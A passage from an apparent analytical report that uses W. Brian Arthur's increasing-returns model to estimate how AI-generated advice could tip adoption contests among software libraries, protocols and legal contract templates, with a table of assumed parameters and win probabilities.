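| AI involved in the choice | 40% | 40% (borrowed) | 14% (stand-in) |
| People accept its choice | 57% | 57% (borrowed) | 57% (borrowed) |
| Would take either option (assumed) | 10–50% | 1–10% | 10–50% |
| Net lean towards A | 45% | 45% (borrowed) | 45% (borrowed) |
| Advice share | 1.0–5.1% | 0.1–1.0% | 0.4–1.8% |
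| Barriers in Arthur's model (assumed) | ±50 | ±10 | ±50 |
| A's chance of winning | 73–99% | 50–55% | 59–86% |

For libraries, A's chance of winning ranges from a noticeable advantage to near certainty, depending almost entirely on how many people are assumed to be willing to take either option. The range also depends on Arthur's assumption of two fixed types of adopter. If tastes are instead spread evenly, so that small leads already change some people's choices, A's chance is only about 54 to 70 per cent. A win also might not last, because libraries are often easy to replace and a new model that recommends the other library could start moving projects back.

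Advice has much less influence on the protocol because most adopters have to match partners who have already chosen, and because strong network effects decide the winner after a few dozen to a hundred adoptions. That protocol would then be very hard to replace. These figures assume that many organisations choose separately. If a committee sets the protocol, its members' use of AI matters far more than everyone else's.

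The average may be misleading for the legal template. In Arthur's model, an advice share of 1 per cent takes well over a thousand adoptions to have its full effect, and some kinds of contract never reach that number. But the legal market could come to depend on a single drafting tool. If one tool wrote 60 per cent of new contracts and always inserted the same clause, and lawyers kept it nine times out of ten without considering another, the advice share would be 54 per cent. In Arthur's model, that is enough to overturn even a clause that has already locked in.
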